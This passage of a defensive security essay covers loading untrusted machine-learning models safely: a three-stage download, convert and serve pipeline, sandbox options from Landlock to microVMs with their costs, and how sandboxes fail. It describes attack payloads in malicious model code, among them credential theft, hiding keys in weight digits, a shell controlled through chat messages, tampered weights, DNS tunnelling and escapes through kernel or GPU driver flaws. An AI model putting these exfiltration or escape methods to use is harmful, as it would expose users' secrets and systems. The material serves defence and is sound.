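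The configuration flaw that Pluto Security found in Transformers is a good test because it bypassed the library's own consent check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289*, the attacker's code ran with the victim's full privileges. Loading the model without network access would have blocked the download of that code, even before anyone discovered the flaw and for people who never updated the library. Pluto Security found that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs nearly three months after the fix.

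This protection works only against attacks that need something outside cl(G). The operating system can't detect whether a class is reading weights to use them or to corrupt them.

### Three stages for one model

The researcher needs a network connection to download the model and may need to run the developers' code to load it, but she doesn't need to do both in the same process. If she splits the job into three stages, each stage needs much less authority.

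First, a plain file-transfer program downloads the repository at a fixed revision and records a cryptographic hash of every file. It doesn't interpret the configuration or import any Python. Using Transformers for this stage would be a mistake because its ordinary loading function downloads files and acts on them in one operation.

In the second stage, the developers' code runs in a sandbox that has no network access or secrets, and produces tensors. In the third, a server loads these tensors with code that the researcher or someone she trusts has reviewed, and answers her messages. Her chat program stays outside and exchanges only text with the server.

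| Authority | Download | Load and convert | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Write to one empty folder | Read the downloaded files; write to temporary storage with a size limit | Read validated tensors and reviewed code |
| Network | The model hub only | None | A local connection from the chat program; no outgoing connections |
| Credentials | None, or a read-only token if the model is restricted | None | None |
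| Processes | The transfer program; nothing from the repository runs | Python and its helpers, with limits on memory and time | The reviewed server |
| Devices | No GPU | No GPU if the conversion can run on the processor | One GPU |
| Outputs | 14 GB of files and their hashes | Up to 14 GB of tensors | Replies |

The limits are specific to this model. For instance, the load stage needs at least 28 GB of disk space, 14 GB for the input and 14 GB for the output. Another model might need more space for its output because the conversion changes the precision of its numbers.

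Credentials are easy to pass on by accident, because programs often keep them in environment variables, which a new process normally inherits. For example, when vLLM spreads a model over several machines using Ray, a system for distributed computing, it copies every environment variable from the main process to the workers, apart from a few exceptions and any that the operator excludes. vLLM's developers warn that the copied variables may include Hugging Face tokens and cloud storage keys. They regard the whole cluster as equally trusted, which is consistent, since anyone who can submit work to Ray can already run code throughout the cluster. A process that loads an untrusted model should instead start with an empty environment by default and receive only the variables it needs.

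Splitting the load into stages helps because an attack may need permissions from more than one stage. If G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the grants in the table, a single process that did all three jobs would have cl(G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ G₃). It could read a token meant for the download and send it out while running the developers' code. With separate stages, the developers' code runs without access to the token.

A shared folder can undo the separation. CERT/CC warned that a Python file that Transformers saved to its cache without consent might run during a later load that the user trusted. If the load stage can write to that cache, its closure includes whatever permissions the later load will have. vLLM's caches carry a similar risk because vLLM loads their contents without checking integrity, and some of the formats can execute code. Only the output in the table should pass from the load stage to the server.

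### Four payloads in the load stage

If the developers' class contains code that steals credentials, like the code in Pluto Security's demonstration, that code would have access to neither secrets nor the network in the load stage. Removing only network access would protect less, because the converted tensors still leave the sandbox and can carry data out. The code could hide a cloud key in the last digits of a few thousand weights, and the attacker could recover it if the researcher later published the converted model. Keeping credentials out of the load stage blocks that route too.

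A remote shell, which lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine, needs a way for commands to come in and results to go out. The load stage has no such connection, but the server does. If the malicious class ran in the server, it could treat certain messages as commands and put the results in its replies. The attacker would need to get text into the researcher's conversations, perhaps through a document she pasted in. The server can't do its job without messages and replies, so the table keeps unreviewed code out of it.

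A payload that encrypts files for ransom cannot access the researcher's papers, and it can read the downloaded model but not change it. It can encrypt the temporary storage and the output, but then the conversion fails and she deletes the sandbox. Without the limits on size and time, it could also fill her disk or occupy her processor indefinitely.

The sandbox can't stop a payload that alters the weights. The load stage exists to read weights and write tensors, so the attack needs only authority in cl(N). A file can pass every format check and still contain a model that behaves differently from the one its developers tested.

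The researcher can avoid this particular problem by changing N. Her weights were already in safetensors, so the server can read the downloaded originals, and she can discard whatever the class wrote. The class then cannot change the weights the server uses, although the originals may themselves be malicious. This works only if the class doesn't have to transform the weights before use. If the weights are in a pickle that only an unrestricted loader will open, getting them requires running the attacker's program.

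### Converting a model in a disposable sandbox

Conversion is most useful for those pickles, which Kellas and colleagues found PyTorch's weights-only loader would refuse. A user who needs one of these models can load it once without restrictions, inside the sandbox, and save the numbers in a tensor-only format. Safetensors is the natural choice. Hugging Face developed it and has since contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*.

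A conversion script might load the pickle, collect its tensors and call the standard function for saving them to a new file. But once the pickle has run in the same Python process, it may have replaced that function or the script's own checks. The user therefore can't trust the script's output, even if she wrote every line of the script herself, and should treat whatever leaves the sandbox as the attacker's data.

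A better arrangement has a trusted program outside the sandbox write the file. It starts with a list of the name, shape and number type of each tensor the architecture requires. For each tensor, it accepts from the sandbox exactly the number of bytes that the shape and number type require, such as 33,554,432 bytes for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of two-byte numbers, and writes the header itself. The sandboxed code can choose those bytes but not the name, the shape or any descriptive text, and it never passes out a Python object, which could carry replaced methods.

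If the sandboxed code writes the file instead, a validator outside the sandbox has to read it without loading it as a model. The validator should limit the size of the header before parsing it, reject unknown or missing names, and confirm that each tensor's position in the file matches its shape, with no gaps or overlaps. It should also remove the free-form metadata. Because the validator reads hostile input, it needs a sandbox too, though a small parser for a simple format is much easier to get right than a loader for arbitrary pickles.

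The server needs a configuration, a tokenizer and a chat template as well as the tensors, so checking only the tensors isn't enough. Copying the repository's configuration would have let Pluto Security's attack reach the server. The trusted program should instead write a new configuration that contains only known fields, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and check each value. A chat template is usually short enough to read or replace. Some pickles also contain label lists and vocabularies, which the user can save as plain text.

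She can check the conversion by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the outputs. This will catch a transposed matrix or a missing layer, but it is poor evidence against tampering because the attacker's code produced the reference outputs.

She should destroy the sandbox after each conversion. Otherwise one model's code could stay behind and alter the next model, or wait until someone puts a credential within reach. A shared conversion service has even more reason to do this, since the next model may belong to somebody else. PyTorch's developers take similar precautions with their releases. According to the project's *Security Policy*, they build each release on a cloud machine that they give up afterwards, because an intruder on a permanent machine could wait for a release build. They also avoid reusing results from earlier builds, which makes the builds much slower, and keep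 the credentials for publishing releases out of the code repository's secret storage.

### When the custom code has to stay

Conversion removes code that runs only while the model loads. But the researcher's class also contains the forward method, which she still needs to run the model after saving the weights again.

Sometimes the method is a minor variation on an architecture that the library already supports, and she can rename the tensors and use the library's version. Otherwise, someone can review the class, remove what the server doesn't need and keep a fixed copy. This is reasonable for a class of a few hundred lines with no unusual dependencies, but much harder if the class loads compiled GPU code, which a reviewer may not be able to read.

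Another approach is to record the calculation as a graph of mathematical operations and run the graph in place of the Python. How safe this is depends on what the operations can do. Digregorio and colleagues report that scikit-learn's documentation describes the graph format ONNX as the most secure way to store its models, while TensorFlow's developers describe their own graph format, SavedModel, as unsafe for untrusted models. TensorFlow advises users to assume that loading an untrusted graph amounts to running arbitrary code, because the operations are so powerful. A model may also be hard to record as a graph if its calculations depend on the input in complicated ways.

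If none of this is practical, the class has to run in the serving sandbox for as long as the researcher uses the model. It still doesn't need her papers, her credentials or an outgoing connection. But N now includes her messages and the model's replies, so the class can store what she types and insert it into a later answer, which may go to someone else if other people use the same server. PyTorch's developers advise users not to give sensitive data to an untrusted model even inside a sandbox, and for a model like this one, that advice follows from the containment condition.

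Siddiq and colleagues found that custom code is rare among the models they counted, so most models don't have this difficulty. The exceptions include new architectures that the standard libraries haven't adopted yet, which are often the ones researchers most want to try.

### What the frameworks advise

The developers of the main frameworks broadly agree that untrusted models are dangerous, but give users quite different instructions. The table compares TensorFlow's guide, PyTorch's policy and the *Security Policy* documents from llama.cpp, vLLM and Hugging Face (the last covers Transformers). Dates and version numbers refer to the copies compared.

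| Framework | Sandbox for untrusted models? | Other advice on models |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (2.6.0) | "Prefer" one | Use safetensors if possible; never load an untrusted file with the weights-only restriction off |
| TensorFlow (June 2026) | Yes | Treat models as programs |
| llama.cpp (March 2026) | "Always" | If isolation is impossible, compare the file's hash with a known good one |
| vLLM (June 2026) | Refers users to PyTorch's policy | Refers users to PyTorch's policy |
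| Transformers (January 2025) | No mention | Use safetensors; always read custom code; fix the revision |

The llama.cpp developers give the firmest advice, although their model format contains no Python. They and TensorFlow's developers both recommend a sandbox when several users share models, on the grounds that nobody can reliably detect a malicious model. The llama.cpp developers also suggest checking a file's hash, which confirms that it is the expected file but not that it is safe.

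Hugging Face's policy for Transformers relies on the user to read the code and decide whether to trust it. This assumes the library will apply that decision, which it hasn't always done. vLLM has had the same problem. According to *CVE-2026-27893* in the US National Vulnerability Database, two of vLLM's model files always turned on `trust_remote_code` when they loaded certain components. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, remote code could therefore run even if the user had refused it.

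PyTorch's developers were more careful, calling their weights-only loader secure "to our knowledge" and noting that it exposes much more to attack than safetensors does. Their caution was justified, since OSV's *PyTorch*, an advisory from April 2025, describes a way to run code despite the restriction, and an OSV entry from January 2026 describes a memory flaw in the same loader.

The policies also define which flaws the developers take responsibility for. The developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and llama.cpp all exclude problems caused by using the software in ways they advise against. TensorFlow's developers, for example, count memory corruption in an operation as a security flaw only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. They also make whoever runs the service responsible for isolating users from one another. These exclusions are defensible because a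 library can't confine code that runs in its own process, and promising to do so would encourage the same misplaced confidence that Keras's safe mode did. But they leave users who ignore the advice about sandboxing with little claim to a fix.

PyTorch's and llama.cpp's developers suggest containers and virtual machines, but don't specify which files, connections or credentials the model should have inside them. A container with access to the researcher's home folder and an open network connection would protect almost nothing she cares about. vLLM's developers describe a milder version of this mistake in a demonstration tool that runs Python written by a model. The tool runs the code in a container that uses the host's network settings by default, so the code may be able to reach internal services. These include the cloud metadata service, from which a cloud machine can often obtain its own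 credentials.

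## Which sandboxes can enforce those limits, and at what cost?

Suppose the developers' class tries to break the rules of the load stage by opening the file in the researcher's home folder where her cloud provider's tools store her access keys, then sending the keys to an outside server. Both actions require system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and hardware. Sandboxes differ in which component handles those requests and how much information that component has when it handles them.

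Sandboxes also differ in their trusted base, the software and hardware that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. A smaller trusted base gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw.

### A separate user account

The oldest method is to run the load under another account on the same machine. When the class tries to open the credentials file, the kernel checks the account against the file's owner and permissions, and denies access if only the owner may read it. Cloud tools normally set the permissions that way, but a workstation usually has many other files that any account can read, possibly including the researcher's papers.

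The connection, however, succeeds, because any ordinary Linux account can use the network unless an administrator adds a firewall rule to block it. On a rented cloud machine, the class might not need the file, since it could request credentials from the metadata service over the network.

Python code runs unmodified under a separate account, and the separation adds no runtime overhead because the kernel checks file permissions for every program anyway. The trusted base is the whole kernel, plus any installed program that runs with an administrator's rights no matter who starts it.

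### Namespaces, seccomp and Landlock

Linux has finer tools, and container software such as Docker combines several of them. A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system. In its own mount namespace, the process can access only the directories that someone put there, so the class can't open the credentials file, which isn't among them. If its network namespace has no outside interface, the connection fails for lack of a route. Docker gives containers a network connection by default, so the user has to switch it off.

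Seccomp filters system calls. Its main weakness, as Brandt, Morris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp*, is that a filter can check which call a program is making but can't safely follow a pointer to text in the program's memory. File names are passed this way, so seccomp can't distinguish the credentials file from the weights. It can stop the connection by refusing to create a network socket, before the class has supplied an address.

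Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, can allow access to some files and block others. Without involving an administrator, a process gives the kernel a list of directories it may read or write and network ports it may use. The kernel applies the list to that process and everything it starts, and the process can never loosen it. The kernel checks the path and refuses to open the credentials file, and it checks the port and refuses the connection. Brandt and colleagues warned that Landlock left UDP, one of the two main internet transport protocols, unrestricted, so they blocked it with seccomp. Landlock gained rules for UDP ports with Linux 7.2 in August 2026, and its maintainer, Salaün (2026), describes them in the manual, *Landlock*. Older kernels still need the seccomp filter.

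Brandt and colleagues added both tools to large astrophysics programs that need to open network connections only during startup. They applied the restrictions after startup and before the program read any user input. One of the programs, a star simulator called Octo-Tiger, took about 92 seconds with or without Landlock. They also tried to get around Landlock, for instance by running a copy of the `sudo` command or opening a shell from inside a text editor. None of these attempts gave them forbidden access, but they could still check whether a file with a guessed name existed in a forbidden directory.

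A model loader could use the same timing by importing PyTorch, opening the weights and confining itself before it runs the developers' class. But Landlock doesn't close files or connections that are already open, and it can't remove a secret that the process has already read into memory. Machine-learning libraries also start many threads, and before a recent addition that Salaün describes, a policy covered only the thread that requested it and that thread's children. All the threads in a process share memory, so confined code could tamper with an unconfined thread and make it perform forbidden operations. Confining a fresh process before Python starts avoids these problems, but the policy must then allow read access to Python's own libraries.

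Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports, so that they keep working on older systems. This makes sense for a program protecting itself against its own bugs. But a model loader that followed this advice on a kernel without Landlock would run a hostile model with no restrictions, so it should refuse to start there instead.

With all of these tools the trusted base still includes the whole Linux kernel, because every permitted system call goes straight to it.

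### Sandlock

Setting up these tools by hand is fiddly, and they can't enforce some policies. Landlock's network rules, for example, filter by port and can't distinguish one server from another. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source program that combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. Wang and Zheng designed it for commands that AI agents run on developers' workstations. That is close to the researcher's situation, with untrusted code on a machine full of private files and often no administrator to help.

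Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that can be set in advance, such as which directories are readable. The kernel enforces these without involving the supervisor, so the class's attempt to open the credentials file fails at Landlock's path check. Landlock also checks connections if the policy restricts only TCP ports, but if the policy names particular hosts, the kernel pauses the connection request and passes it to the supervisor, which compares the destination with the permitted list.

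The class might evade this check because the destination address is in its own memory. After the supervisor approves one address, a second thread might swap in another before the kernel reads it. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself on a duplicate of the class's socket.

Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to startup time on a Linux workstation, and that Docker was about 44 times slower to run a trivial command. Redis, a database that makes many small network requests, handled 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise. A short message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when they went through the supervisor, which would hardly matter to a download but could slow a program that exchanges millions of messages.

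Python ran unmodified, including packages with compiled parts, once the team had granted access to temporary directories. They didn't load a model, and their machine had 8 GB of memory, too little for the researcher's weights. Sandlock passed all ten of the team's checks of whether it permitted and refused what its policy specified, but these tested ordinary requests and are little evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

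Sandlock's resource limits are weaker than its file rules. The supervisor counts the address space a program requests, which can be much more than the memory it uses. A loader that maps a 14 GB weights file and then allocates another 14 GB to copy the weights into the network might need a 28 GB limit, even if much of the file is never in memory at the same time as the copy. Wang and Zheng recommend using cgroups, the kernel's own resource limits, to contain code that deliberately tries to exhaust memory.

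Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws and assumes the supervisor is trustworthy. Its developers say a virtual machine remains the right choice for services where hostile customers share a machine. But Sandlock can connect stages with different permissions, so the researcher could use it for the three-stage load without setting up containers.

### Passing open files instead of names

FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has a sandbox called Capsicum that works much like Hardy's capabilities. According to Brandt and colleagues, a process that enters Capsicum's restricted mode can no longer use file paths. It can work only with files it already has open.

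The kernel therefore refuses the class's request because it asks for a file by its path, without consulting any list of forbidden files. New connections fail too. The trusted base is the FreeBSD kernel. The policy, that a process may use only what was open when it entered the mode, is short enough to check at a glance.

Programmers would have to modify ordinary model code to run it in this mode. Python finds modules by their paths, so an `import` statement that reads a new file would fail after the process entered the mode. A loader would have to either import everything first, including the developers' class, whose code would then run unconfined, or use a trusted helper that opened modules on request.

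### gVisor answers with a second kernel

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. According to its documentation, it has two main components. The Sentry is a kernel that runs as an ordinary process and answers the program's system calls, and the Gofer gives the container access to files. The developers wrote gVisor in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in kernels.

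When the class tries to open the credentials file, the request goes to the Sentry. The Sentry looks for the file among the directories that the Gofer has exposed, doesn't find it and returns an error. The real kernel never receives a request for that path. The Sentry also has its own network stack, so it refuses the connection if the sandbox has no outside network. If the user has left the network on, a firewall has to block the connection.

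The trusted base consists of the Sentry, the Gofer and the host's kernel, though the class can't make system calls to the host directly. Most Python code should run unmodified because the Sentry imitates Linux. The imitation is incomplete, however, and Wang and Zheng warn that build tools with unusual requirements may have trouble.

gVisor's costs depend on what the program does. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, ordinary processor instructions run at full speed because gVisor doesn't interpret them, and machine learning should therefore lose little. The developers checked this by training a small TensorFlow network. Programs that make many small system calls do much worse. In tests by Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, a web-server benchmark took 220 milliseconds in gVisor and 15 in Docker. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a competing sandbox, so their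 comparisons deserve some caution.

Reading files is slower too, which matters more for loading. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of AI agents in healthcare, put the overhead at roughly 20 to 40% for sequential reads, plus 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that the Gofer and its protocol severely hampered gVisor's file access. gVisor's developers later added directfs, a mode in which the Gofer hands the Sentry open directories so that it can read files itself. gVisor (2023) reported that this reduced running time by 12% on realistic workloads. But directfs weakens security, since the older arrangement let the developers put stricter system-call filters around the Sentry.

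According to the performance guide, gVisor adds no overhead to accessing memory that is already in place. However, *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that gVisor started from a lower baseline in a test that kept allocating memory, because it has to maintain two layers of page mappings. When loading 14 GB of weights, this overhead would occur mostly at the start.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual simulated hardware removed. It runs its own guest kernel, and a program on the host called a virtual machine monitor supplies a few simple devices. Firecracker is a monitor built for short-lived cloud programs. Kata Containers puts each group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), and people can use it through familiar container tools.

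The class's request to open the credentials file goes to the guest kernel and fails because the file isn't on the guest's disk. Even if the class exploits a bug to take over the guest kernel, it can't read the file, because the host has given the guest a virtual disk containing only the model. Likewise, the connection fails if the virtual machine has no network device. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for confining AI agents, uses Firecracker partly because it lets the host choose exactly which communication channels a guest gets.

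The trusted base includes the monitor, the processor's virtualisation features and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that manages virtual machines. Moore and Zenla argue that the base includes the whole host kernel, since KVM runs inside it. That is technically right, but the guest can reach far less of that kernel than a container can.

Ordinary Python runs unmodified on the guest's Linux system, but the researcher may have trouble running the microVM itself. Many cloud machines are already virtual machines, and Firecracker works inside one only if the provider supports nested virtualisation.

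Published startup times for Firecracker vary widely. Wang and Zheng give about 100 milliseconds, *Tracekit Box* gives the low hundreds, and Moore and Zenla measured 2,422. Moore and Zenla say their figure is higher than Firecracker's own because they timed everything up to a running container, while Firecracker's covers only the virtual machine's boot. By Moore and Zenla's measure, Kata took 1,913 milliseconds, gVisor 684 and Docker 572.

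Computation inside a microVM should be nearly as fast as outside. In Moore and Zenla's prime-number processor test, Kata and gVisor both came within 1% of Docker's speed, but Firecracker ran at only half of it. Moore and Zenla suspect that the container software they used with Firecracker made poor use of the four virtual processors, so the result probably reflects that setup more than Firecracker itself.

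### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that web browsers and other programs can run safely. Code in this format, called a module, has no instruction for opening a file or making a network connection. To do either, it must call a function provided by the program that runs it, called the runtime. WASI, a standard set of these functions, lets the runtime grant access to individual directories.

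If the runtime grants access only to the model's directory, the runtime itself rejects the class's request for the credentials file, without making a system call for that path. If it supplies no networking functions, the class has no function to call to reach the network. This is close to Hardy's idea of a capability. The trusted base can be small, consisting of the runtime, the functions it supplies and whatever parts of the operating system those functions use.

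The researcher's class wouldn't run in WebAssembly as it is. Python can run there, but PyTorch contains a great deal of compiled machine code that someone would have to rebuild. WebAssembly's original format also uses 32-bit addresses, which limit a block of memory to 4 GiB, less than a third of the size of this model's weights. A newer 64-bit version removes that limit in runtimes that support it.

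Speed depends heavily on how the runtime executes the module. *TinyContainer* (2026) compared ways of running a small neural network on microcontrollers. Doing all the calculations in an interpreter was very slow, and passing them to native code outside the module was much faster. That native code must then be trusted, because it processes whatever numbers and sizes the untrusted module sends it. These results may not carry over to a workstation, where runtimes usually compile modules to machine code, but the trade-off between speed and the amount of trusted code would remain.

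### What a 14 GB load might cost

None of these tests loaded a model the size of the researcher's, but they give some idea of which steps would slow down, because the overhead comes mostly from system calls. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, traced models as they loaded and ran. Multiplying matrices required no system calls, so the overhead of tracing inference depended little on the model's size. During loading, the overhead grew roughly in proportion to the size of the file.

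File-reading speed therefore matters most. In a test from *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024), reading a 50 MiB file into memory took 87 milliseconds in an ordinary container and 123 in a Firecracker microVM. gVisor took about 1.3 times as long as the microVM, or roughly 160 milliseconds. If reading time grew in proportion to file size, 14 GB would take about 23 seconds in the container, 33 in Firecracker and 43 in gVisor. These estimates are rough, because fixed overhead has a larger effect on a small test file and a real load also depends on the disk and the file format. Still, they suggest that a researcher who loads a model once and uses it all afternoon would lose perhaps twenty seconds with gVisor rather than the container.

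Startup time matters more to a service that starts thousands of sandboxes an hour. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes pools of sandboxes that start in advance and wait for work. Importing large libraries adds further delay, which *Readie* (2026) avoids by saving a snapshot of the memory of a sandbox that has already loaded them, then starting new sandboxes from it. A service that loads models would have to take the snapshot before any of the model's code ran, because a later snapshot could carry one model's malicious code into every subsequent load.

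### Why name lookups and download hosts count as network access

So far the load stage has had no network access, which is the easiest policy to enforce. People often want to allow a little egress (traffic leaving the sandbox), perhaps so that a class can fetch a missing file, but a small exception can permit much more than they intended.

To reach a server by name, a program first looks up the server's address in the domain name system, or DNS. The request goes to a resolver, which passes it on to the name server responsible for that domain. Whoever runs that name server can see the names looked up under the domain, so a program can send them stolen data by putting it in a name. Brandt and colleagues note that this technique, DNS tunnelling, is well documented in real intrusions. A name can have up to 253 characters, so a typical cloud key would fit in one lookup. The key would leave with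 that lookup even if a firewall refused the connection that follows.

This works even if the sandbox can contact only a trusted local resolver, because the resolver forwards the query. An example policy in Salaün's manual allows DNS by opening port 53. Landlock's rules don't specify hosts, so a program under that policy can send data to port 53 on any server. The example is meant to show how to write rules, not to contain hostile code, but a user could easily copy it to do that.

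Sandlock looks up the permitted host names once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the resulting addresses fixed, so an attacker gains nothing by changing a domain's address later. It doesn't allow wildcards such as "any server in this domain", because the supervisor would have no definite address to check.

A fixed list of permitted hosts does not control what those hosts accept. If the class may contact only the model hub, it could still carry an access token for the attacker's account and upload the researcher's files there, since the hub accepts uploads as well as downloads. A firewall that checks destinations would allow the upload because the hub is a permitted server. Wang and Zheng point out that a permitted address may also serve sites that an attacker controls, as many sites can share one address.

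Sandlock can also restrict requests by method and path, so a program could be allowed to download one repository but not upload anything. Most traffic is encrypted, so to read it Sandlock has to act as an intermediary whose certificate the sandboxed program trusts. Even a download request can leak a small amount of data through its path to anyone who can read the server's logs.

Other tools filter traffic by domain. *Tracekit Box* reports that Anthropic's sandbox-runtime uses a proxy, a program that forwards only permitted traffic. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, tested Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product for coding agents, and found that users could change the list of permitted domains while a sandbox was running and see which domains it had contacted. That record could help someone notice an unexpected lookup, though usually after the data had left the sandbox.

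The three-stage load avoids most of these difficulties, because the stage that runs the developers' code needs neither DNS nor the hub.

### Would ordinary models still load?

A strict sandbox is useless if harmless models keep failing in it. The best evidence on this comes from Digregorio and colleagues, who set out to list all the operating system services that models normally use. They ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded the system calls. They then grouped the calls into actions, such as reading a particular file or starting a process, and checked by hand that an attacker couldn't misuse any action they allowed.

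The lists covered loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference in TensorFlow. Each of these five combinations needed between 4 and 21 rules, with only 27 different rules in all. The team then tested the lists on 77,974 other models from Hugging Face, 334 models from an earlier study and 31 demonstrations of attacks. Their tool caught every attack that aimed to compromise the machine and raised no false alarms.

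The tool logs violations but doesn't block them, so it is a scanner, not a sandbox. Monitoring also has to wait until the framework has started up, because startup involves many requests that loading doesn't. However, Landlock or a container could enforce most of the tool's rules, which suggests that a user could confine standard models tightly with few failures. The researcher's custom class is harder to confine because it may have legitimate but unusual needs, such as compiling code for a GPU, and somebody would have to decide whether to permit them.

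### Who uses sandboxes

Cloud companies already sandbox their customers' programs. According to Prasakis, Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running short programs, and Fargate, its service for running containers. gVisor's developers say Google's managed container service offers gVisor as an option called GKE Sandbox.

The sandbox on such a service is there to protect the provider and its other customers, so a researcher who loads a model on it gets less protection than she might expect. If her cloud key and her papers are inside the sandbox with the model, the class can read them without escaping. gVisor's developers similarly say that a trusted database gains little from a sandbox because the user's data is already inside. Desktop products can also expose a user's files. Prasakis found that Docker Sandboxes automatically shares the folder where the user starts it, so the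 code could read a credentials file in that folder.

The model hubs don't fill the gap either, so users have to set up a sandbox themselves. Many people in a comparable position don't. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of AI coding agents, which also run unreviewed code on people's own machines. Only 26 (38%) used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried.

Among those who didn't use a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users complained most often about getting network connections to work and having to set up their tools again, followed by sharing files. These are partly complaints about the restrictions themselves, since sharing every file and port would make a sandbox more convenient but remove most of its protection. Still, nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

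Prasakis recruited people through his own contacts, a startup community and university forums, and calls the results anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the general rate may well be lower. Loading a model is also simpler than running a coding agent, because it needs no network and only one folder, so most of the complaints wouldn't apply.

For a single user on her own Linux machine, Landlock with seccomp, or Sandlock on top of them, starts quickly enough to use on every load. A microVM is worth the extra seconds for a service that loads strangers' models, or for anyone whose machine holds secrets valuable enough to attract an attacker with a kernel exploit. The table describes each sandbox with its network switched off wherever possible. The startup times come from Moore and Zenla, except for Sandlock's.

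| Sandbox | What refuses the credentials file | What refuses the connection | Trusted base | Ordinary Python model code | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Kernel's permission check, if only the owner can read the file | Nothing, without a firewall rule | Linux kernel; programs with administrator's rights | Runs | None added |
| Namespaces (Docker) | Kernel: no such file in the process's view | Kernel: no route | Linux kernel; container software | Runs | 572 ms to start |
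| Landlock with seccomp | Kernel's path check | Kernel's port check, or refusal to create a socket | Linux kernel | Runs | None measurable in a 92-second simulation |
| Sandlock | Kernel's path check | Kernel, or the supervisor if rules name hosts | Linux kernel; supervisor | Runs | About 5 ms to start; 35 µs per exchange through the supervisor |
| Capsicum | Kernel refuses all paths | Kernel refuses new connections | FreeBSD kernel | Needs changes | Mainly programming effort |
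| gVisor | Sentry: no such file | Sentry's network stack | Sentry; Gofer; host kernel | Usually runs | 684 ms to start; reads 20–40% slower; little effect on computation |
| Firecracker or Kata | Guest kernel: no such file on the virtual disk | No network device | Monitor; KVM and host kernel; processor | Runs | 1.9–2.4 s to start; reads about 40% slower in Firecracker |
| WebAssembly | Runtime: directory not granted | No networking function to call | Runtime and the functions it supplies; host kernel | Compiled parts need rebuilding | Inference very slow in an interpreter |

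## Can the code break out, and does GPU access make that easier?

The kernel runs code to block the class from reading the credentials file, and that code may have bugs. In the containment condition, an exploitable bug in this boundary enlarges cl(G), the set of everything the class can reach, even though nobody granted a new permission. The risk depends on how much privileged software the class can send requests to, and GPU access adds a lot of it.

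### What hostile code can attack

In a container, or under Landlock and seccomp, the class sends its system calls directly to the host's kernel. Seccomp can block many of Linux's hundreds of system calls, but Python and PyTorch need a good number of them, and a serious flaw in any permitted call could give the class control of the machine. The software that sets up a container is another target because it usually runs with administrator rights. In November 2025, the developers of runc, which starts most containers, fixed three flaws that could let code escape.

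To escape gVisor, the class must first exploit a flaw in the Sentry, the substitute kernel that answers its system calls. Even then, a seccomp filter blocks most calls from the Sentry to the host. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a flaw in the Linux kernel. The Sentry handles the relevant calls itself, so the class can't reach the flaw, and the filter would stop even a compromised Sentry from making the calls an exploit needs. An escape therefore usually requires two flaws, one in the Sentry and one in the small part of the host's kernel that the filter leaves open.

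Escaping a microVM also usually requires two flaws, one in the guest kernel and one in the monitor, KVM or the processor. Each virtual device is code that reads requests from the guest, so fewer devices mean fewer places to attack. An early AWS description of Firecracker listed only a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard.

Firecracker's developers have since added more devices, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. The release notes for Firecracker 1.14.4 describe a bug in resizable memory that could leave a guest with access to memory that Firecracker had treated as freed. InfoQ (2026) wrote that a container escape in one session of an Amazon service built on Firecracker "cannot reach another session or the host". That is true if the escape exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, but a flaw in Firecracker or KVM could let an attacker cross the boundary.

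A WebAssembly module runs in the same process as its runtime, so the runtime's compiler has to ensure that the module accesses only its own memory. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, had a compiler bug, fixed in 2023, that let a module read and write outside its own memory. A module that exploits such a bug gains the permissions of the runtime's process, so that process should also run in an operating-system sandbox.

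An attacker who publishes a malicious model for strangers to download doesn't know which sandbox or kernel version they run. An exploit for one kernel may fail on another, and using a flaw that defenders don't know about risks revealing it to them. An ordinary container will therefore stop many attacks on individual users. A service that runs the same software on thousands of machines is a better target, because an attacker can prepare for that software. So is a workstation whose owner rarely installs updates, since exploits for published flaws still work on it.

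### What a GPU adds

In the three-stage load, only the server has access to a GPU. Many people instead load a model straight onto the GPU, so the process running the developers' code needs GPU access too.

On Linux, programs use an NVIDIA GPU through device files, which are files that represent hardware. A program opens one of these files and sends requests using `ioctl`, a system call whose effect depends on the device. On an ordinary machine, NVIDIA's driver handles these requests inside the host's kernel, so a flaw in the driver can be as serious as one in the kernel itself.

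Allowing GPU access may take one line in a sandbox's policy, but it exposes a large interface. In *nvproxy*, a change proposed to gVisor in 2026, ibondarenko1 counted 183 known control commands. Most of the detail in an `ioctl` request is in the data it points to, which seccomp can't safely check, just as it can't safely check file names.

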